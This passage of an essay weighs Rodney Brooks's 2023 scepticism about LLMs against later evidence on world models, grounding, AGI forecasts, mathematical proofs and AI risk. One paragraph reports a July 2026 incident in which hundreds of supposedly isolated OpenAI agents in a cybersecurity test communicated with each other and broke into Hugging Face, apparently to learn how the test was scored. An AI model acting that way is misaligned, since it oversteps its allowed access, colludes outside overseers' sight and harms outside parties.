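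They then trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, the force is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. A program searched for the formula that best fitted the network's answers. It found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and some of the formulas left out distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

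Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame part of the failure on how the network received its data. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 tokens, and the network started training with no information that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. It learned this only roughly, though it needed this to work out distances. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to help the network cope with its own small errors. When given a long record of past positions, the network fitted ellipses to the orbits, much as Johannes Kepler did in the 17th century. When given only the most recent positions, it developed representations of Newtonian force.

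The researchers chose these restrictions knowing the right answer, so the experiment does not show that an LLM would discover physics unaided. But the original test was also very demanding. Kepler would have failed it because he had no law of gravity, even though his ellipses correctly described the planets' paths. A network can likewise fail the test and still have learned more than correlations.

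### From small networks to LLMs

All of these networks were far smaller than GPT-4, and most learned from a single kind of data. The evidence on LLMs trained on ordinary text is more mixed. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) cites work that found geographical coordinates inside such models, and other work in which they failed to keep track of changing situations. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) reports that, in planning problems, LLMs without special training are poor at predicting what an action will do or whether it is allowed. Further training on carefully chosen examples gave them a partial world model.

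More training of the same kind may not fill every gap. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) reports on small transformers that learned artificial worlds one step at a time. They were right on 100% of the steps they had seen, but on less than 1% of the inverse steps that the researchers had held back. Making the networks larger or training them longer did not help. The same network got 97% right when it trained on steps in combination. These networks had at most about 10 million parameters, so the result only suggests that LLMs might have the same problem.

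Brooks was therefore wrong if he meant that a network that learns from correlations can contain only correlations, but he had a better case if he meant that an LLM's model of the world is patchy.

### Images, robots and trial and error

The claim that an LLM has no connection to the world was already doubtful for GPT-4, which accepted images, and is more doubtful for later systems. Lee (2026) reports in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* that in July 2023, two months after the interview, Google announced RT-2, a text-and-image model it had trained to produce robot actions directly. Such training connects words with camera images and motor actions, so a robot using the model is not in the position of someone hearing Klingon.

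*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that once developers turn observations and actions into tokens, a model can use ordinary next-token training to learn both how the world responds to an action and which action to take.

A model can connect words to things by trial and error even without a robot. If it practises on a computer, it can delete a file and find that the file is gone. *Intelligence without Robots*, an early reply to Brooks, argued that operating systems and databases are real environments too, and cheaper to experiment with than robots. Such practice could ground "file" and "delete", but it would do little to ground words for physical objects, such as "cup".

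Brooks asks for more than this. Since 1991 he has distinguished being situated, or responding to the here and now, from being embodied, or having a body and directly feeling the results of its actions. In his view, a robot with a face and a voice that holds a sensible conversation is situated but not really embodied. In the scorecard, he argued that current training methods ignore the forces and inertia of real robots and turn them into "just apps with legs and arms". That is a serious objection to using such robots to help a frail person out of a bath, but it is much narrower than the claim that a model has no connection to the world. It does not show that a model trained on many pictures of cups cannot connect the word "cup" with actual cups.

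### The Chinese Room

The remaining claim is that a system without grounding cannot understand. Seven months after the interview, Brooks reconsidered it with unusual candour, along with two other old debates, in *Three Things That LLMs Have Made Us Rethink*.

Brooks wrote that the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation, had "evaporated". ChatGPT had the command of language that people once expected only from an intelligent machine, yet hardly anyone now treated the test as decisive. Brooks also discussed Noam Chomsky's theory that people are born with a universal grammar. Chomsky's followers at MIT had insisted that statistical methods would never produce anything useful in language, and Brooks recalled shouting at them in hiring meetings. ChatGPT had proved them wrong. But it had learned from vastly more language than a child hears, so he thought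 that children might still need something inborn.

He had more trouble with the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of instructions in English. Messages in Chinese come in through a slot, and the person follows the instructions to send out sensible replies in Chinese. To people outside, the person seems to understand Chinese, but the person is only manipulating symbols. Searle concluded that a computer does not understand merely by running a program.

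Brooks thought ChatGPT was a real-life Chinese Room. He asked it in Chinese who the artist Ai Weiwei was, and people told him the answer was in perfectly good Chinese. Yet ChatGPT had no exposure to the spoken language and processed the written characters only as numbers.

But Brooks had argued against Searle's Chinese room thought experiment in his 2002 book *Flesh and Machines*. He replied that the whole system of person, rules and notes understands Chinese even though the person does not, just as no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands it. He also replied that a person following the rules by hand would need decades, so the system would be far too slow to take part in normal life. That slowness makes it hard to believe that the room understands, but it has no bearing on whether a computer running the same rules quickly would understand.

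ChatGPT did run them quickly, and Brooks admitted that by his old argument he would have to say that it understood Chinese. But he still did not believe that a machine could understand "in the same way we do" without grounding in physical reality. He concluded that "My old self and my today self are not being intellectually coherent", and he expected to spend the next few years working out what to change.

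Brooks may have been too hard on himself. His replies to Searle show only that a system might understand even if the person inside it does not, so he could stand by them without accepting that every system with fluent output understands. He could add that understanding also requires grounding.

Brooks lacks a good reason for adding the grounding requirement. He and others had long argued that human language depends so heavily on things outside language that a program like ChatGPT could never sustain a human level of performance. ChatGPT seemed to refute that prediction, at least "as long as you don't poke it too deep". Brooks called these arguments "challenged or broken" and said that he did not yet know how to fix them. To repair them, he would need to name something else that a system without grounding cannot do. Failure at physical work would not be enough, because a robot could understand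 a request to help someone out of a bath and still be unable to do it.

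## Whether AGI was far off and the alarm misplaced

Even if GPT-4 lacked general competence, a successor might soon acquire it. Brooks doubted this largely because he had heard the same promise so many times. His March 2023 essay lists about 25 earlier hopes, starting with the belief of John McCarthy, a founder of the field, that the computers of the 1960s were powerful enough for AGI. Later entries include "knowledge-based systems" and IBM's quiz champion Watson, both of which were supposed to revolutionise medicine. Self-driving cars and neural networks each appear three times.

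### The argument from past hype

If 25 such hopes were premature, it is sensible to start by assuming that the 26th probably is too, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any technology that finally works has failed every time before that. The entries also overlap. Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026) traces LLMs back to a 1943 mathematical model of the neuron, through an improved version from 1960 and the image-labelling networks of 2012. So although the hopes for the neural networks on his list were premature, some of those networks were early stages of the technology he was judging.

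Amara's law does not settle the timing either, because it contrasts the short run with the long run but does not specify how long the long run is. Brooks admitted that this was the question. In 2017 he illustrated the law with GPS. The first satellites went up in 1978 to help the US military place bombs precisely, and many in the military still distrusted the system in the 1990s. Today it also helps synchronise the electrical grid. In 2023 Brooks added Ada Lovelace's 1843 remark that people who have overrated a new thing tend to undervalue it afterwards. He had the risk of undervaluing in mind when he asked whether he was "just pattern matching".

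One reason Brooks's 2017 essay gives for expecting a long wait is that people extend exponential trends too far. The storage in a $400 iPod doubled every year from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. At that rate it would have reached 160,000 by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256, because customers had stopped needing more once their music fitted. Brooks thought AI lacked even a trend of this kind. He called the success of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, "an isolated event", and said that no law determined when the next one would come. The paper that introduced the transformer had appeared three months earlier. This does not refute him, since he had allowed for further surprises, but the lack of a law was no reason to expect a long wait.

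Another reason is that people replace equipment slowly. Brooks had seen factory computers running a version of Windows from 1990, and American nuclear missiles still relied on eight-inch floppy disks. This is a good argument about robots and cars, but LLMs reach people through computers and phones they already own. Brooks replied in 2026 that even software typically takes 20 years or more to spread. Either way, slow adoption delays AI's effect on the economy, but a laboratory could build AGI while factories were still using old equipment.

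### The Wright brothers and the midterm

Two months before the interview, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working at OpenAI, made fun of people who were unimpressed by GPT-4. In *On overexcitable children*, he imagines the Wright brothers circling a cornfield in their Flyer while the local children gape. The children's parents dismiss the plane as a toy that only "seems-to-fly" and sidesteps the real mystery of how birds fly. Aaronson told a commenter that he wrote such things because "Chomsky and his allies" were filling his news feed, so he was not answering Brooks.

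Another commenter objected that nobody expects a scaled-up Boeing to do what an eagle does. The objection is better than it looks, because Aaronson's satire defends the importance of GPT-4, and someone could agree that the Flyer really flew and still doubt that AGI was near.

Aaronson's argument about scaling is a stronger challenge to Brooks. In 2017 Brooks thought AGI was possible in principle, but that people were very far from understanding how to build it and were perhaps not clever enough to find out. Aaronson thought they might not need to understand it. He wrote that if an AI system comes to understand something, it will be because its builders gave it a general rule for learning and a vast number of examples. The blogger Scott Alexander made a related point, reprinted in the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *GPT-4*, that lemurs were unimpressive for millions of years, then "scaled up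 a bit and took over the world". The example shows that present weakness is a poor guide to what a larger version can do, although most animals that grew bigger brains did not take over the world.

The economist Bryan Caplan had already staked money on an argument close to Brooks's. After ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics midterm, Caplan (2023) argued in *AI Bet!* that at least 95% of new technologies overpromise and underdeliver. He bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett $500 that no AI would get As on at least five of six of his exams by January 2029. Within three months, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same midterm, where 60 was enough for an A. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that "base rates have clearly failed me" and said he would have expected a C that year and a B in three years.

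Caplan suspected that the exam had got into the training data, so he gave GPT-4 a new one. It got the highest score in the class (Caplan, 2023, *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*). He did not concede the bet, because he still gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. Barnett was also not yet sure that GPT-4 was good enough to win the bet (*GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*).

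Caplan gave the base rate too much weight. If only 5% of hyped technologies live up to their promise, and those are ten times as likely as the rest (an invented figure) to go from a D to an A in three months, then the odds that a technology making that jump will live up to its promise rise from 1:19 to 10:19, or a probability of about 34%. Brooks could reply that exam results are a much weaker sign of a real breakthrough than this assumes, because a machine can pass an exam without the competence a student would need. That may be right, but then his argument from history depends on his argument about performance and adds less to it than 25 failures would suggest.

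### How his forecasts have done

Brooks ended the March 2023 essay with nine forecasts for the years to 2030. A few were almost certain to come true, such as his predictions that people would build surprising things with GPTs, both good and bad, and that there would be new categories of pornography. Several others have no clear test, including his forecasts that Wikipedia would become a "rock solid authority" on almost everything, that misinformation would drown out "any signal at all", and that creative applications would keep their "horrible edge cases". He also predicted confusion over whether generated code infringes copyright, and a growing business in certifying that software contains no unlicensed code, which someone could check by counting the certifiers in 2030.

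He also correctly predicted that it would become easier to build, from scratch, software that closely resembles existing products. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, says that coding assistants have made "real progress" and no longer cause the grief he had with ChatGPT. In 2017 he argued that AI was far from improving itself because no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. That gap has closed much sooner than his tone in 2017 suggested.

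Brooks's older predictions, made on January 1, 2018, came with dates, and those about hardware did well. He said that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. Waymo, the market leader, served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, according to *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026). He also said that electric cars would not make up 30% of American car sales before 2027, and in 2025 they made up less than 8.5%.

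But most of these predictions take the form "no earlier than", so they can fail only if the event happens before the stated date. Brooks acknowledges this, and expects to mark his dates for people on Mars as "not wrong" in the 2030s even if nobody has gone. When he also gave a latest date, he was sometimes too optimistic, as when he predicted weekly tourist flights to the edge of space by 2026.

Brooks was generous to himself on the prediction most relevant here. In 2018 he predicted that a "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts LLMs as that thing. But LLMs are deep learning, and he explains in his own scorecard that they are built from the same kind of networks with more layers. He was right that something big would arrive in about 2023.

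It is too early to judge the forecast in the headline, because "a decade or so" from May 2023 runs to about 2033. Brooks himself seems to have expected a much later date, since in 2018 he predicted that a robot that understands people as well as a six-year-old does would arrive in 2050 or later.

Recent forecasts of AI progress in general have tended to be too low, contrary to what the history of hype would suggest. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have given fairly accurate forecasts.

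Saying that almost everyone underestimated AI progress may be a little strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was nearly exact on a very hard mathematics test (40%, against an actual 40.7%) and 20 percentage points too low on a hacking test. Some people expected too much. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own detailed scenario, in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027, and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. That is fairly close for a scenario many would have called wild. Brooks made no benchmark forecasts, so these results don't test his predictions directly, and he could fairly say that benchmarks measure performance rather than competence. But the results do mean that discounting AI enthusiasts'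 predictions, which had served him well for decades, worked badly in 2025 and 2026.

### Originality and the mathematics of 2026

Brooks's boldest claim in the essay was that GPTs would never produce original work by themselves, "no matter how big" they became. Mathematics is a good test of this, because an open problem has no existing proof to copy.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the result, and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists it among its sources on how expectations of AGI changed that year. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The newsletter Understanding AI reported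 that Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude. Alpöge guided the approach at first, so some of the originality may be human, but described being "far outpaced" by Claude near the end.

Brooks accepted that systems containing GPTs would one day be original, but said that "some other sort of engine attached to them" would supply the originality. His defenders could say that this engine now exists as proof checkers and reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.

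A proof checker is indeed attached to a model from outside. The Riemann proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. But a checker only accepts or rejects a proof, and something else has to come up with it.

Reinforcement learning is the better candidate for the other engine. Brooks listed it separately from neural networks in 2023, and he still treats the two as distinct technologies in *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does* (Brooks, 2026). But reinforcement learning changes the model's own parameters, so no second engine is running when the finished model produces an idea. OpenAI had also used it to fine-tune GPT-4, which Brooks treated as an ordinary GPT. If reinforcement learning is the other engine, GPT-4 already had one, and the forecast did not apply to the model he was writing about. He may still be right that size alone would not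 have been enough, but the 2026 results can't be used to check this because developers changed the training as well as the size.

### Robots, boxes and people in the loop

The forecast that there would be "no viable robotics applications" of GPTs by 2030 has held up better. Google's robot model RT-2 undermined Brooks's reason for the forecast but did not settle whether useful products would arrive by then. The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* reports that AI-powered robots struggle with simple tasks such as untangling cables and chopping vegetables. According to Brooks, the makers of humanoid robots had not shown them doing practical work by January 2026, and their plans for robots in homes relied on a remote human operator. Brooks runs a competing robot business, but the Wall Street Journal reported that heads of humanoid companies said much the same.

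He also doubts that robots need language. Slashdot's *MIT Robotics Pioneer Rodney Brooks On Generative AI* quotes him on a warehouse with 10,000 orders to ship in two hours, where talking to the robots would only slow things down. This is true of a warehouse, where the orders are already data, but much less obvious in a home, where the person giving instructions would probably want to speak.

Boxing in has a more mixed record. Brooks wrote in January that more training does not necessarily improve LLMs but "boxing things in does", giving coding assistants as his example. The effects of training and boxing in are hard to separate. Todd credits recent progress to larger-scale training, reinforcement learning, more computing time per answer, and "scaffolding", the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. Only scaffolding looks much like boxing in, and its main purpose is to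 let a model do more.

Brooks had also said that GPTs would be "completely bad" with no person in the loop. "Completely" was wrong, because OpenAI's agents now finish almost half of their longer research tasks, although a person still has to check which tasks those are.

People also remain in the loop of systems that look autonomous. When the power failed across much of San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's taxis encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The cars can treat these as four-way stops, but they sometimes request confirmation from a human, and there were so many requests at once that stationary taxis blocked intersections. Waymo responded by letting the cars act more decisively. This is a small example of a general problem for Brooks's advice, because people in the loop are expensive and slow, and companies have good reasons to remove them.

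### From "not AGI" to "calm down"

Brooks told people to be calm about the arrival of superhuman AI and the end of the world. But in March 2023 he also expected "lots of damaging misuse" of LLMs, and he thought GPTs were dangerous when users did not realise they needed to check the output.

Brooks makes his fullest argument for calm in the 2017 essay, under the heading "Hollywood scenarios". Films tend to change one thing and leave the rest of the world as it was. In *Blade Runner*, a detective uses a pay phone to call a robot that can pass for human. Brooks thought that people who fear AI make the same mistake. Long before any machine wanted to destroy us, there would be less intelligent ones that were just annoying, then some that were "really grumpy", and then some that were belligerent. People would have time to adjust both the machines and the world.

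Brooks also rejected the idea that a machine might cause disaster by pursuing a badly chosen goal, such as making as many paper clips as possible. He argued that a program clever enough to outwit human society would understand the problems it was causing. It probably would, but understanding that people object is different from being trained to care, and Brooks did not explain why the first would lead to the second.

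Alexander's reply does not depend on GPT understanding anything. In the passage that the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki reprints, alien archaeologists study a future GPT that has killed all humans. They conclude that it was only matching patterns from the lives of Alexander the Great and Caesar, and never had any true intelligence. The story shows that "it isn't AGI" and "it isn't dangerous" are separate claims and that the second needs its own evidence, though it does not show that such an outcome is likely.

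In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluation group, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. The attack did not require humanlike general ability or any hatred of people, which supports the risk writers' argument. The incident also fits Brooks's expectation that lesser trouble would come first and serve as a warning.

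Whether the warning helps depends on how quickly people can respond, and two of Brooks's arguments about this are in tension. He says that society will adapt as machines become more troublesome, but also that organisations take decades to change. In "Four Time Scales" he adds that once a technology works in the laboratory, major improvements can arrive every six months or so. If so, the machines could easily change faster than the rules and habits meant to contain them. He pointed out in 2017 that people lived safely with horses for thousands of years without proving any theorems about them, but horses changed far more slowly than these machines might.

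The alarm has also spread among people who build these systems. 80,000 Hours cites a statement by more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies, calling for an international effort to develop ways to manage the speed of AI development. Their concern is hard to attribute to the influence of films, though it does not prove that the danger is real.

### What Brooks thought by late 2026

Brooks has changed his mind about some of this, though less than events might have led him to. His ten-year predictions, first set out in 2025 in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, run to January 2036 and do not mention AGI. He expects robot hands to remain "pathetic" compared with human ones. He expects useful LLMs to be boxed in by a lot of surrounding machinery and to be able to explain which data led to an answer. He also expects researchers to try replacements for today's artificial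 neurons, with no clear winner by 2036.

In August 2026 Brooks still argued that new technologies reshape the economy slowly. He said that those that had done so, such as electricity in homes and container shipping, each took more than 50 years of large-scale use. When a reader suggested that such changes might be getting faster, Brooks appears to have replied by accusing the reader of wanting to be "amongst the chosen". That accusation is a guess about the reader's motives and doesn't address whether the changes are getting faster.

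Brooks is less certain about the limits of AI in the November post. He now sees neural networks and reinforcement learning "having tremendous success after success". He compares them to steam power, which began by pumping water out of coal mines in 1712, then drove factories, trains and ships, and stopped producing major new uses around 1900. He writes that current methods may stop producing major new uses too, but nobody knows when, or how far they can go. In 2023 he had said that LLMs might lead somewhere interesting, "but not AGI", which is hard to be sure of if nobody knows how far the methods can go.

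Steam is an odd example for someone who wants people to calm down, since by Brooks's own account it transformed the world "again and again" for about two hundred years. He draws two lessons from it, "Things work until they don't" and "Things don't work until they do." He offers the second as a reason to start work now on whatever will replace today's methods, but it is also the best short objection to his list of 25 false heralds.
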